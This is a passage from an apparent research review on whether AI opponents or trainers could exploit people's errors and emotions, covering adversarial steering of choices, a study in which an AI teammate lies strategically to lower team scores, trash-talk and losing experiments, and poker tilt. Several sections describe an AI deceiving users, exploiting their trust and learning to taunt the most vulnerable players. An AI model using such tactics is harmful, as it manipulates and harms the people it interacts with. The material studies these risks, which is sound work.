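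Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan propose a remedy for extrapolation error. If an adversary fails on people, the experimenter can add those people's responses to the data, retrain the learner model and repeat. They expect this will often work, though their experiments covered only one round. For an error-seeking trainer, the new data would include people's reactions to the trainer itself. If some of its moves had annoyed them and they had played worse afterwards, the next learner model could learn this tilted play, which the first round lacked, and the next adversary could exploit it.

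### Later experiments with people and language models

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), the adversary posed as a teammate. Three people and an AI assistant answered 25 trivia questions together. After discussing each question, each person divided points among the four team members, and the team scored the points given to members who had answered correctly. For the first ten questions, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. For the next fifteen, it chose between a right and a wrong answer, aiming to lower the team's score.

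The assistant planned using a model of how people adjust their trust. When it lied, it sided with the team member who had been right most often so far, if that person was wrong on the current question. It also had to tell the truth often enough to keep some influence. Musaffar and colleagues compared attacks based on two models of trust. The attack using a neural network fitted to people's play lowered scores in 13 teams (p < 0.01), while the one using a simpler psychological formula produced no significant drop in 12 teams (p = 0.12).

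All the teams met the honest assistant first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop, but it would not readily explain why one attack did significantly more damage than the other (p < 0.05). This again suggests that a more accurate model of people makes an adversary more harmful. The attack worked by getting teams to misplace their trust, and the researchers did not measure emotion. The teams learned to distrust the assistant only after it had done damage.

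Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied Dezfouli and colleagues' method to four language models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. They fitted a learner model to each and trained adversaries for the bandit and investment tasks, but left out the go/no-go task. In the bandit task the share of target choices rose steeply:

| Language model | Before the adversary | With the adversary |
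|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The last three were easier to steer than people because they rarely changed their choice, even after it went unrewarded. In the investment game, the same caution protected GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which sent so little that the selfish adversary ended up with less than they did. It earned 377 units from GPT-3.5 and 273 from people. In the bandit task, the adversaries steered people and programs with much the same tactics, which work on anything that repeats a choice after a reward. The success of these tactics with people is therefore not evidence that they worked through emotion.

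In *Attractor Inversion*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues studied which people are most easily steered. They fitted networks with a memory of only four numbers to the bandit and go/no-go tasks. The small memory let them work out where each person's preferences would settle if the same outcome kept recurring. They claim that this resting point, taken before any manipulation, predicts how far the adversary will shift the person (r = −0.60), which would account for a little over a third of the variation between people. They class 36% of people as resistant and describe them as nearly indifferent between the options at the start.

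George and colleagues want to use this method to protect users. An auditor would fit the small network to a user's record and raise an alarm if the resting point moved outside its natural range. Someone on tilt after a run of bad luck might set off the same alarm, because the method uses only the person's choices. An opponent with the same records could also use the prediction to pick out the people who are easiest to steer.

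## Experiments on insults and discouraging talk from an opponent

An opponent that can talk can insult a player without giving up any moves. Researchers have tested hostile talk on people doing tasks as different as video games and basketball free throws. In each experiment the researchers decided who would hear it, so no opponent learned from a reward whom to provoke or how. People did worse at some tasks when an opponent was hostile, better at others and about the same at the rest.

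### A robot that criticised its opponent

At Carnegie Mellon University, Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, had 40 people play a security game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that sat across the table. In each of 35 rounds the player saw eight gates and chose one to attack. The screen gave each gate's reward, its penalty and the probability that the robot had put a guard there. An unguarded gate paid the reward and a guarded one cost the penalty, so the average value of a gate was

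reward × (1 − chance of a guard) − penalty × chance of a guard.

A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of a guard is worth 5 points on average. One with a reward of 10, a penalty of 6 and a 50% chance of a guard is worth only 2, although its reward is larger. Choosing any gate but the one with the highest average value is an error. Players learned their results only after the last round, so a run of bad luck could not upset them during the game.

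The robot Pepper played the same optimal strategy against everyone, but it encouraged 20 of the players and discouraged the other 20. A simple word-prediction program, trained on film scripts, had produced its remarks beforehand by filling in the blanks in a set of sentences. The program used a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative, so one group heard "you are a great player" and the other heard "you are a terrible player". The remarks did not depend on how well the person was playing.

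To measure how rationally people chose, the researchers used a quantal response model, which assumes that people pick better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing a particular gate is

exp(λ × value of that gate) / sum of exp(λ × value) over all eight gates.

When λ is 0, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player chooses the most valuable gate more reliably. Roth and colleagues found that the best-fitting λ was 0.51 for the discouraged players and 0.58 for the encouraged ones. This gap is small in practice. Given only the two gates in the example, a player with a λ of 0.58 would pick the better one about 85% of the time, compared with about 82% for a player with a λ of 0.51.

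The paper concludes that discouraging comments made people play less rationally, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in λ. Each λ is estimated from all of a group's rounds together, so a few unusual players could have produced the gap. Of the 20 discouraged players, 16 outscored the robot, compared with 15 of the 20 encouraged players, a difference that was not significant. Since Pepper never played in silence, the experiment cannot show whether criticism worsened people's play or praise improved it.

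Some of the players, probably about ten judging by the paper's statistics, went on to a second session in which Pepper reversed its tone. Their results point in different directions:

| Order of remarks | λ in first session | λ in second session |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging, then encouraging | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Encouraging, then discouraging | 0.23 | 0.30 |

In the first session the discouraged players chose more rationally than the encouraged ones, the reverse of the overall result. In the second session those same players were encouraged, and they again chose more rationally. The simplest explanation is that the more rational players happened to hear the criticism first and stayed ahead whatever the robot told them.

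Both groups also improved, presumably through practice. On average, λ rose by 28% in players who moved from praise to criticism and by 21% in those who moved the other way. If criticism made people less rational, the first group should have improved less. Roth and colleagues suggest that the earlier praise was still encouraging them.

Pepper's criticism seems to have affected people's mood. Discouraged players felt less happy after the game than encouraged ones (p = 0.037), and one told the researchers, "It kept making me doubt myself." But 12 of the 40 players thought the robot was trying to distract them. Eight of them had heard criticism and four had heard praise. One of those four compared the game to doing homework while a friend kept talking. If the discouraged players really did choose worse, that may be because the remarks interrupted them more.

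### Distraction without anger

Under the settled-state test, a mistake caused only by distraction still counts as skill-revealing, but one caused by anger at an insult counts as emotionally induced.

Ring, Kavussanu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Opponent Verbal Antisocial Behaviour on Anger, Attention, and Performance*, tried to separate the effect of insults from that of distraction. Sixty sports students at a British university took ten basketball free throws alone, then ten more against a rival for a place in a £30 prize draw. The rival, who was working for the researchers, insulted 20 of the students five times, just before certain throws, with remarks such as "A blind man would score better than you". Another 20 heard merely distracting remarks, such as "Look at that squirrel". The rival watched the rest in silence.

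The insults made people angrier than distracting remarks (such as a comment about a squirrel) or silence did, by more than 0.8 standard deviations in each case. Both kinds of remark distracted people about equally, and more than silence did. Neither changed how well they threw.

Ring and colleagues nevertheless argue that anger harms performance indirectly. In the competition, angrier people reported more distraction, and more distracted people scored fewer baskets. But everyone rated their feelings after the ten throws, so missing may have caused the anger and the distraction. Angrier people had also scored fewer baskets in the opening round, before anyone insulted them.

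The experiment found no effect on throwing, but a modest one is still possible because a test with 60 people could reliably detect only large differences. Ethics rules also limited how offensive the insults could be. Most of the students had rarely or never played basketball, and experts might react differently. The players may also have made up for their lapses in attention by trying harder. In a survey by Conmy that Ring and colleagues cite, 83% of college athletes said trash talk inspired them to try to play better.

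The timing of errors could help to separate distraction from anger, because a distracting remark should mainly affect the throw it interrupts, while anger could carry over to later throws. The rival spoke before the first, third, fourth, seventh and ninth throws, so comparing these with the other five might have shown whether the insults had a lasting effect. The researchers compared only the totals, and with so few throws per person, they would probably have needed many more people to make this comparison.

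Results from video games are also mixed. *Trash talk in a competitive setting* (Conmy, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 players of Madden NFL 08, an American-football game, who had to keep silent in one game and could trash-talk in another. Those silenced in the first game had less confidence in their ability and were in a worse mood than those who could talk. Because the talkers could answer back, the study mainly tests the effect of being allowed to trash-talk. If answering back protects a player's mood, a program that taunted people who couldn't reply might upset them more than a human rival would. According to Ring and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Conmy, also with a football video game, found no effect of trash talk on performance.

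UConn Today's *‘Trash Talk’ Really Can Put Players Off Their Game, UConn Researcher Finds* (2019) reports an experiment by McDermott, a University of Connecticut researcher, in which insults did worsen play in the racing game Mario Kart. The results may differ because a racing driver has no time to recover from a lapse in attention, whereas the students took their free throws at their own pace. If so, the same taunt on a chess site might do more harm in a one-minute game than in a slow one.

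### Insults that made people try harder

*Trash-talking* (Yip, Schweitzer and Nurmohamed, 2018) provides the best evidence that hostile talk can improve performance. In most of its six experiments, two people chatted online for two minutes and then learned that they would compete for a dollar. Before the contest, someone working for the researchers took over one side of the chat. Half the people received neutral messages and the rest trash talk such as "i'm going to beat you so bad".

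In four of the experiments, people had two minutes to drag on-screen sliders to exact positions, a dull task that depends mostly on effort. The other experiments used word puzzles and a problem that calls for insight.

| Measure | People compared | After neutral messages | After insults or trash talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders placed, original experiment | 178 | 4.15 | 5.57 |
| Sliders placed, repeat with new insults | 182 | 5.63 | 6.30 |
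| Sliders placed, easier version | 142 | 15.60 | 17.56 |
| Sliders placed, competing with the sender | 126 | 5.42 | 6.32 |
| Sliders placed, cooperating with the sender | 130 | 5.74 | 4.84 |
| Anagrams solved | 136 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| People who overstated their anagram score | 136 | 21% | 37% |
| People who solved the candle problem | 205 | 52% | 37% |

In all four slider contests, people placed more sliders after trash talk. The repeat experiment also included people who had exchanged only neutral messages with their opponent and people who had received no messages. Both groups placed fewer sliders than those who had received trash talk, so the neutral messages did not cause the difference. People who had received trash talk were also more likely to see their opponent as a rival, which statistically accounted for part of their extra effort.

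Participants who received trash talk also wanted their rival to lose. In one version of their experiment, Yip and colleagues told all participants that they had won and let them divide a bonus. They could take 75 cents and leave the rival 60, or take 60 cents and leave the rival nothing. After trash talk, 19% gave up 15 cents to leave the rival nothing, while nobody did so after neutral messages.

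The effect reversed when a teammate sent the insults. People who expected to share a prize with the sender placed fewer sliders after being insulted than after neutral messages. A chess trainer is an opponent during the game, but its pupil may see it as being on their side. An insult from the trainer could therefore reduce the pupil's effort, even though the same insult from a rival would increase it.

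In the anagram contest, trash talk did not change how many words people solved, but it made them more likely to cheat when they marked their own answers. The researchers detected this with hidden carbon paper that had copied the original answers. In online chess, an angry player might cheat by looking up an engine's moves. They would then make fewer errors, so an error-seeking opponent who had provoked them would earn less reward.

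The clearest case of trash talk making people fail is an experiment by Yip and colleagues that used the candle problem. The task is to fix a candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table or floor, using only the candle, matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Yip and colleagues expected people who had received trash talk to spend some of their attention on repairing their self-image. They did not measure anger or attention, so the experiment cannot show how the trash talk led people to fail.

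The slider result is more secure because it appeared four times, while the candle result comes from a single experiment and was only moderately significant (p = 0.028). We can learn little about errors from the slider task, because the researchers counted how many sliders people placed correctly in two minutes. A chess player who became equally determined might move faster, and could make more mistakes or fewer.

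### A hostile robot that only watched

Pepper talked while people were choosing, so even friendly remarks could interrupt them. In a 2018 study by Spatola and colleagues, a robot was pleasant or unpleasant to people beforehand, then stood by while they worked. They took the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word appears in, a task that is harder when the word names another colour. According to Futurism, 58 young adults took the test alone, then again either alone or with the robot in the room.

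*Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* reports that the mismatched words gave people less trouble when the unpleasant robot was watching than when a pleasant robot watched or when they were alone. The robot gave no social signals during the test, which may be why hostility helped here but seemed to do slight harm in the security game. An unpleasant watcher might keep people alert, while unpleasant chatter also breaks their concentration.

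This kind of alertness might not reduce an error-seeking opponent's reward. *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance* combines many experiments in which people did the Stroop test in the presence of others, most with no hostile robot. The presence of others reduced the delay caused by mismatched words by about 0.3 standard deviations but had no clear effect on how many answers people got right. If an unpleasant robot has a similar effect, people would answer faster but make just as many errors.

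Distraction/conflict theory may explain why performance falls on some tasks and improves on others. As *How does social evaluation influence Hot and Cool inhibitory control in adolescence?* describes it, being observed overloads people and narrows their attention. This helps when a task depends on a few central cues, such as the colour of a word, and hurts when it depends on many.

If insults work in the same way, the theory fits several of these results. People placed more sliders after trash talk, and each slider has only one target number. They solved the candle problem less often, and it requires noticing an unexpected use for the box. In the security game they had to weigh 24 numbers in every round, so any harm from Pepper's criticism would also fit. A chess position also contains many cues, which suggests that talk would harm play more often than it helped.

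The theory does not require anyone to be angry or sad. But people did better with the unpleasant robot in the room than with the pleasant one, so the mere presence of an observer cannot explain everything. The robot's earlier unpleasantness must also have mattered, perhaps because it made people feel threatened.

### Learning whom to taunt

An opponent that learned by trial and error could find out which players make more errors after taunts without knowing why taunts work. Human intuition is a poor guide to their effects. In a pilot study by Yip and colleagues, people who imagined sending trash talk expected it to make the other person less focused, but not more motivated. A program that counted errors would detect when a taunt backfired.

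Suppose, with invented numbers, that every player makes an error in 10% of decisions without taunts. Taunts raise this to 13% for half the players and lower it to 8% for the other half, who concentrate harder. Over 40 decisions, an opponent can expect an average of 4.0 errors per player if it taunts nobody, 4.2 if it taunts everyone, and 4.6 if it taunts only the vulnerable half. An experiment that measured only the average effect would find a very small increase of 0.2 errors per player, but an opponent that taunted selectively would gain three times as much.

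Finding the vulnerable players takes many games. An experimenter would need about 1,800 decisions with taunts and 1,800 without, or roughly 90 games in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in a single player at the usual 5% significance level. A learning program could act on weaker evidence. It could also combine the records of many players and look for signs that predict who will react badly, such as an angry reply in the chat.

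In the candle experiment, 48% of participants failed after neutral messages and 63% failed after trash talk. An opponent might therefore learn to save its insults for positions that call for an unfamiliar idea. A coach would use the same positions to find out what a pupil knows. If the trash talk in the experiment never helped anyone find the answer, about 15 of every 63 people who failed after it would otherwise have succeeded. A coach who saw only the failures would overestimate how many pupils lacked the idea.

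It is less clear how long a taunt would keep earning the opponent reward. People in the experiments by Yip and colleagues worked for only two or three minutes after the messages, too short a time to show whether an insult still affects play half an hour later. Someone playing for fun at home could also leave the game or mute the chat at the first insult. In the original slider experiment, 173 of the 178 people used almost the whole two minutes even though they could stop whenever they liked, but they had come to a laboratory for a $10 fee.

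## Experiments on losing and on facing a stronger opponent

An opponent can also affect people just by playing well. In one experiment, people competing against a robot arm got less done and felt less able when the robot was faster, but the number of mistakes they made did not detectably change. Other experiments have found that people tend to act faster, and sometimes less accurately, just after a loss.

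### A race against a robot arm

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had 60 people sit facing a robot arm and compete with it at a dull task. Each side received strings of 20 characters, counted the Gs and put a block in a bin marked 3, 4 or 5. A correct answer earned a point. After a wrong one, the person had to wait ten seconds before submitting another.

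Everyone played ten two-minute rounds for prizes of $0.10 to $3.80, on top of a $10 fee. For each round the researchers drew the prize at random, along with a robot speed that would give it a final score between about 5 and 45. A lottery then decided whether the person won the prize. Their chance of winning, in per cent, was

50 + person's score − robot's score.

Someone who scored 20 therefore had a 65% chance of winning against a robot that scored 5, and a 25% chance against one that scored 45. The screen showed the robot's projected score, and a voice read out the person's current chance of winning every five seconds. People could stop working whenever they liked.

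Participants scored 20.4 points per round on average. Raising the robot's score from 5 to 45 lowered the human score by 1.72 points, or 8.4% (p = 0.002). The effect is small, but each person faced both slow and fast robots, so differences between people cannot explain it.

After every round, people also rated their confidence in their ability to do the task from 1 to 7. The same increase in the robot's score lowered this rating by about 0.9 points, and still by more than 0.8 points when the researchers controlled for the person's own score. People therefore seem to have judged their ability by comparing themselves with the robot, and not only by their own score, although the task was the same in every round.

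People gave a little over two wrong answers per round. They made an estimated quarter of a mistake more against the fastest robot than against the slowest, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.086), and the true increase could be zero or as much as half a mistake. Discouragement therefore reduced the number of answers without a detectable rise in errors, so an opponent rewarded for the number of errors would have gained little by speeding up. One rewarded for the error rate would have gained slightly more, because with fewer answers, the same number of mistakes would have raised the share of wrong answers from about 9.6% to 10.4%.

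Some participants explained how they decided how hard to try. One worked less against fast robots because "my efforts would have less gain". This was a misunderstanding, since every point added one percentage point to the chance of winning, whatever the robot scored. Another skipped rounds that looked too hard or paid too little, and a third tried hardest when the chance of winning was lowest. In six of the ten rounds, at least one person scored zero. The average drop of 8.4% could mean that most people slowed down a little, or that about one in twelve did nothing when the robot was fast.

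The loss of confidence may depend on how people are paid. In a follow-up to their earlier study, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) found that a better robot worsened people's view of themselves when earnings were "subtractive", but this effect weakened or reversed when earnings were "additive". A pupil who benefits from having a strong trainer may likewise be less discouraged by the trainer's strength than a rival would be.

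### Why a strong rival can discourage effort

If people cared only about money and the cost of effort, the robot's speed should not have changed how hard they worked, because an extra point always bought the same increase in their chance of winning. Gill and Prowse (2012), in *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, explain the discouragement effect by loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please. They assume that people measure gains and losses against what they expected to receive. For a prize v and a chance of winning P, a person's overall satisfaction is

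vP − λvP(1 − P) − cost of effort.

The first term is the expected prize, and the second is the expected loss from disappointment. The parameter λ measures how much more a disappointment hurts than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases. The quantity P(1 − P) is largest when the chance of winning is 50% and is zero when either result is certain, because a person who is sure of the result cannot be disappointed by it.

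Someone with a 25% chance of winning does not expect much. Working harder improves their chance but also raises their hopes, so losing would hurt more, which offsets part of the benefit. For someone with a 65% chance, working harder makes the win more certain and so reduces the expected disappointment.

Gill and Prowse estimate that λ averages about 1.73. With a prize of £2, an extra point adds 2p to either person's expected winnings. Once disappointment is included, the point is worth about 3p to the person with a 65% chance of winning, but only 0.3p to the person with a 25% chance. If the effort of earning another point feels as bad as losing 1p, the first person keeps working and the second stops.

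This explanation works only if people's expectations change during the contest, for example when they see the rival's score. If a person compared the result with a fixed expectation, the rival's score would again make no difference.

Gill and Prowse tested the theory on 120 students in Oxford, using a two-minute slider task like the one in Yip and colleagues' experiments on insults. In each of ten rounds, one student in a pair went first, and the other saw the first student's score before starting. The lottery worked like the later one with the robot, with prizes from 10p to £3.90. At the top prize, when the first student placed 40 more sliders, the second placed about 6 fewer, a drop of 24% from the average. For prizes below £2, the first student's score had no significant effect on the second's.

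Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed these results to compare them with their own. Averaged over all prizes, a human rival completing 40 more sliders lowered the second student's score by 1.8 points, almost the same as the 1.72-point drop against the robot. The average effect of the human rival was not significant (p = 0.089), and the tasks were different, so the close match may be partly chance.

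The theory also predicts more discouragement when the prize is larger, because there is more to be disappointed about. This happened in the contests between students but not in those with the robot, where people did not even work detectably harder for larger prizes. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that they may have cared about winning each round regardless of the money, perhaps because the voice kept drawing attention to their chances.

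Neither experiment measured disappointment directly. Gill and Prowse inferred it from how hard people worked, and acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence of the psychological processes involved. In their model, people also seem to differ widely. About 17% have a λ below zero, which means they would work harder against a stronger rival, like the participant who tried hardest when the robot was far ahead.

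If the model is right, people's output is a poor guide to how much a contest bothers them. The model implies that disappointment aversion reduced the second students' winnings by less than a penny each over the whole experiment, but that they would have paid about 79p per round to be rid of it. A trainer that monitored only its pupils' play could miss most of their discomfort.

### Faster responses after a loss

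A single loss can also change what people do next. Verbruggen, Chambers and colleagues studied this in *Winning and Losing* (2016), which reports five experiments with a total of 180 students. On each trial, the students could take a guaranteed number of points or gamble for more. For example, they could take 50 points or a 25% chance of 200, which are worth the same on average. They saw the result and then pressed a key to start the next trial. Chance decided whether a gamble won, so a loss did not indicate that someone was already playing badly.

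In the first experiment, students started the next trial 485 milliseconds after a lost gamble, compared with 573 after a win and 669 after taking the guaranteed points. With the guaranteed option as a baseline, these times show that losses made people faster, rather than wins making them slower. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A direct and conceptual replication of post-loss speeding when gambling*, found the same pattern in the laboratory and online.

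Some evidence suggests that frustration was responsible. In the second experiment, students rated how pleased they were with the result from 0 to 100, averaging 16 after losses and 73 after wins. In the combined data, they also started faster after missing a large prize than after missing a small one. But the researchers found no significant difference in speed between each student's more and less unpleasant losses.

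Pressing a key to continue cannot be an error, so these results show haste rather than worse decisions. To test whether losses affected other decisions, Verbruggen and colleagues had students alternate between gambling and judging whether a grey circle was dark or light. Students neither won nor lost points for judging the circles. In the fourth experiment, they judged the circles faster after a loss than after a win, but their accuracy was about the same (69.9% and 71.2%).

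In the fifth experiment, the shades were easier to tell apart, but on a quarter of the trials the circle turned blue and the students had to hold back their response. On the other trials, their accuracy was 90.5% after a lost gamble, 92.6% after taking the guaranteed points and 93.2% after a win. They made about 40% more errors after a loss than after a win (p = 0.009), although the circles were no harder to judge. The researchers suggest that students may have started the next trial before they were ready.

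This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that losing can cause errors. If frustration made the students start too soon, then emotion caused the extra errors. But the evidence is only moderate, because the fourth experiment found no reliable difference.

The effect also seems to fade quickly. In the fourth experiment, students started their next gamble sooner after a loss, even when they had to judge a circle in between. In the fifth, where the task in between required more caution, this difference was no longer significant. Chess also requires caution, so the effect of a small setback might wear off after a move or two. The students risked only a few points at a time, so these results may not apply to large losses in real poker.

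### Exploiting predictable choices

In rock-paper-scissors, a loss can make players more predictable. In an experiment by Dyson and colleagues, the 31 students tended to switch throws after losing but had no reliable habit after winning.

*Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* (Dyson, 2021) found a similar pattern in another 36 people, who played 270 rounds each. They switched throws after 77% of losses, whereas a random player would switch 67% of the time. After wins they repeated their throw 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance.

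An opponent could exploit this habit. When people in Dyson's experiment could play without interruption, they repeated a losing throw 23.4% of the time and switched to each of the other two throws about 38% of the time. For a player who has just lost with rock, the opponent's options for the next round are:

| Opponent's throw | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain per 100 rounds |
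|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 38.2% | 38.5% | −0.3 |
| Paper | 23.4% | 38.2% | −14.8 |
| Scissors | 38.5% | 23.4% | +15.1 |

The opponent should throw scissors, because only rock beats scissors and the player is unlikely to choose rock again. More generally, after each win it should choose the throw that the player's last throw beats. About a third of rounds follow a loss, so if the player did not adapt, the opponent would gain roughly 5 stakes per 100 rounds overall. An opponent that profits in this way has a reason to make the player lose, even if it gets no reward for winning itself.

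Dyson also tested a program designed to exploit a different pattern. Every six rounds, it chose throws that would have beaten the player's previous six. The 36 people who faced it lost 33.4% of their rounds, compared with 33.9% for those who faced the random computer. They had only slight preferences for particular throws, which gave the program little to exploit. They also switched throws after 80% of their losses, but the program did not use this habit.

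A more flexible program can look for each player's own habits. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used Markov models, which estimate the next throw from a fixed number of recent rounds, to predict people's choices and beat them. This flexibility matters because not everyone switches after losing. In one experiment in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, people played roughly at random as a group, and individuals were no more likely to show the expected habits than to play without bias.

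It is unclear whether emotion causes people to switch throws after a loss. In *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, Forder and Dyson (2016) varied how much wins and losses were worth. More valuable wins made people more likely to repeat a winning throw, but the size of a loss did not change how often they switched. If anger caused the switching, larger losses would probably have increased it. The habit may be automatic, in which case a calm player would have it too and the resulting errors would be skill-revealing.

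Haste may not be the cause either, although Dyson (2021) argues that it makes decisions worse. In some rounds he slowed people down by making them press an extra key before each throw. This reduced switching after losses only against an opponent that overplayed one throw, where the share of losses followed by a switch fell from 77% to 70%. It did not reduce switching against the random computer or the program that looked for favourite throws.

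### More errors, less effort or an early exit

Of these reactions, haste after a loss benefits an error-seeking opponent most directly, because it can come with more errors on the next decision. Discouragement by a strong rival is less useful to the opponent because it mainly lowers effort, and people who respond by skipping a round make no errors in it.

Whether lower effort leads to more errors probably depends on the task. In the letter-counting contest, people who felt discouraged could answer fewer questions. A chess player must move every turn or resign, so one who keeps playing but stops trying will think less about each move and may blunder more often. The robot experiment therefore does not rule out that demoralising a chess player would produce more errors, but none of these experiments tested this.

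These experiments also provide little evidence about when people quit for good. The students who played rock-paper-scissors had to complete a fixed number of rounds for course credit, and people who skipped a round against the robot still had other rounds to play. Someone on a losing streak at home can close the game at any time.

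## What players say about tilt

Much of what researchers know about tilt comes from asking online poker players to recall it. These players can lose months of winnings in an evening, far more than students risk in a laboratory. Their accounts suggest that tilt often begins with a sense of injustice and can keep people playing when they would do better to stop.

### From disbelief to chasing losses

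Palomäki (2013), in *New Perspectives on Emotional Processes and Decision Making*, describes a study he ran with Laakasuo and Salmela. They asked Finnish players to write about a time they had lost a personally significant amount of money playing online at home. Sixty people replied, 58 of them men. The researchers set aside six joke replies and looked for themes in the other 54 stories, which averaged 166 words.

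The researchers pieced together a typical sequence from these themes. Players first felt numbness or disbelief after a large loss, usually from a "bad beat" (losing a hand they were very likely to win). One man compared the feeling to being anaesthetised. They then felt what the researchers call moral indignation, a conviction that the loss was unfair. To put this right, they began chasing, which means gambling on to try to win the money back quickly. Afterwards they felt disappointed in themselves, anxious or depressed, and some could not sleep. One 23-year-old had lost two months' winnings in a day. Some players skipped stages, for example feeling indignant without first feeling numb.

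One player thought it unfair when his opponent happened to hold a stronger hand, and equally unfair when he lost with the stronger hand himself. Palomäki explains this reaction using a pair of aces, the best starting hand in Texas hold'em. A player who bets everything on aces before the shared cards appear, and is called by one opponent, wins about 80% of the time. If the pot holds €200, the hand is worth €160 on average, but the player receives either €200 or nothing and tends to feel entitled to the full €200. Yet such losses are routine, since a player who makes this bet ten times has an 89% chance of losing at least once.

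Chasing matters to the incentive to provoke because a player who is chasing stays at the table. In the invented example with 40 decisions, an opponent rewarded for the number of errors lost out if the player went on tilt and soon quit. One man wrote that he had played longer than usual because variance, the ordinary spread of good and bad luck, had "mistreated" him. But the researchers had asked for stories about large losses, so they may have heard more from people who chased than from people who quit after one bad hand.

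The stories also rely on memory. Some experienced players described events from years earlier, and Laakasuo (2015) mentions in *Healthy Individuals' Decision Making in Online Poker* that players report memory gaps while on tilt. They may remember the unlucky card and the anger better than the decisions that followed. The researchers had only the stories and no records of the hands.

Experience seemed to change what upset people. Inexperienced players often got angry about bad luck, while experienced players tended to dismiss it as variance and get angry at their own mistakes. An error-seeking opponent might therefore upset an experienced player just by drawing out a skill-revealing error, and the player's annoyance could then lead to emotionally induced errors. This could also happen in chess, where there are no unlucky cards to get angry about.

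### Which players report the most severe tilt

The same three researchers then surveyed 417 Finnish poker players, 31 of them women. Players answered four questions about how often and how strongly they had tilted during their last six months of active play, and how much harm it had done. Eleven more items measured sensitivity to losses, with statements such as "I feel losing is unfair".

Sensitivity to losses predicted the severity of tilt better than anything else in the survey. Among players with similar experience, those who scored one point higher on the seven-point sensitivity scale reported tilt about 0.6 points more severe. Part of this link comes from overlapping wording in the questionnaire. It defined tilt as losing control because of strong negative emotion, and many of its sensitivity statements are about negative emotion after losing.

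Palomäki and his colleagues expected experienced players to report less severe tilt, but they reported more. The simplest explanation is that they play more. Suppose a novice tilts once every 2,000 hands and plays 10,000 hands in six months. A regular who tilts once every 10,000 hands but plays 100,000 in the same period will tilt ten times, while the novice will tilt five times. Experienced players may also notice a loss of control that beginners would miss.

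A survey of 1,007 video gamers supports the first explanation. Cregan and colleagues found that people who spent more hours playing had a higher risk of tilt, while those with more years of experience had a lower risk. The poker researchers measured experience with a single scale that combined years of play, size of stakes and number of hands, so they could not separate the two effects. The experienced poker players who believed experience had reduced their tilt reported less severe tilt.

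Surveys like these also miss people who gave up poker because they could not bear losing. In a sample of 478 players, Laakasuo found that more experienced players were slightly less prone to fear and anxiety (r = −0.18). He thinks this is because emotionally stable people are more likely to keep playing. The Helsinki researchers recruited mainly through poker forums and social media, and some forum members who distrusted the research said they would boycott it.

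Tilt also overlaps with problem gambling, since both involve chasing losses and losing control. Palomäki did not measure problem gambling in his studies, but Laakasuo found that players who were more sensitive to losses scored higher on a standard questionnaire about it (r = 0.24). More experienced players also scored higher (r = 0.20), although they were no less satisfied with their lives. He argues that such questionnaires suit poker badly, because a professional who plays long hours can look like a problem gambler. It is therefore unclear how much of the tilt reported in poker surveys comes from gambling itself and would be absent in someone who plays chess for fun.

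### Poker decisions with a right answer

Two of the Helsinki studies tested players' decisions and asked about their feelings. In the first, Palomäki and his colleagues gave 354 players two written scenarios with an opponent who kept betting everything. The player could call (match the bet) or fold (give up the hand), and folding was correct both times. Each extra point on the ten-point experience scale raised the odds of a correct answer by 20% in one scenario and 13% in the other.

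Nobody tried to upset these players, so the result mainly shows who could work out the odds. Among the least experienced players, those who said they tended to dwell on bad outcomes made better decisions, perhaps because going over mistakes helps beginners learn. Players answered online and could have used poker software to find the right answer.

Laakasuo's experiment did try to make people angry. He randomly assigned 459 players, all with at least a year's experience, to read one of two stories and imagine themselves as the narrator. In one, the narrator finds their partner having sex with their best friend. In the other, the couple spend an ordinary evening together. The players then made five decisions to call or fold. Calling is correct when

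chance of winning × pot after the call > cost of the call.

For example, a €50 call that brings the pot to €150 is profitable on average only if the player's chance of winning is above one third.

During the decisions, half the players saw a pair of eyes on the screen that followed their mouse cursor. The others saw a black box that tilted as the cursor moved. Among players who saw the eyes, those who had read the betrayal story chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had read the neutral story. Among players who saw the box, the story made no significant difference.

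This is close to the settled-state test, because everyone faced the same decisions and only their emotional state was meant to differ. If the results are taken at face value, players who saw the eyes made errors in 27% of decisions when calm and 45% when angry. If anger never prevented a mistake, it caused two in five of the angry players' errors.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. A gap of 18 percentage points would be a very large effect, since players' scores had a standard deviation of only 21 points, but Laakasuo estimates that the effect explained only about 1% of the variation in scores. He also reports that the eyes made a significant difference at the 5% level, but the test statistic in his text (F = 3.70) falls just short of that threshold.

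Laakasuo used the eyes as a stand-in for other people, and concludes that anger harms poker decisions especially in a social setting. If he is right, an error-seeking program with a face might gain more from an angry player than one that shows only a board. His experiment shows that anger caused by a story about infidelity can carry over into poker decisions, but it doesn't show whether an opponent could cause that anger through play.

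### Tilt in video games

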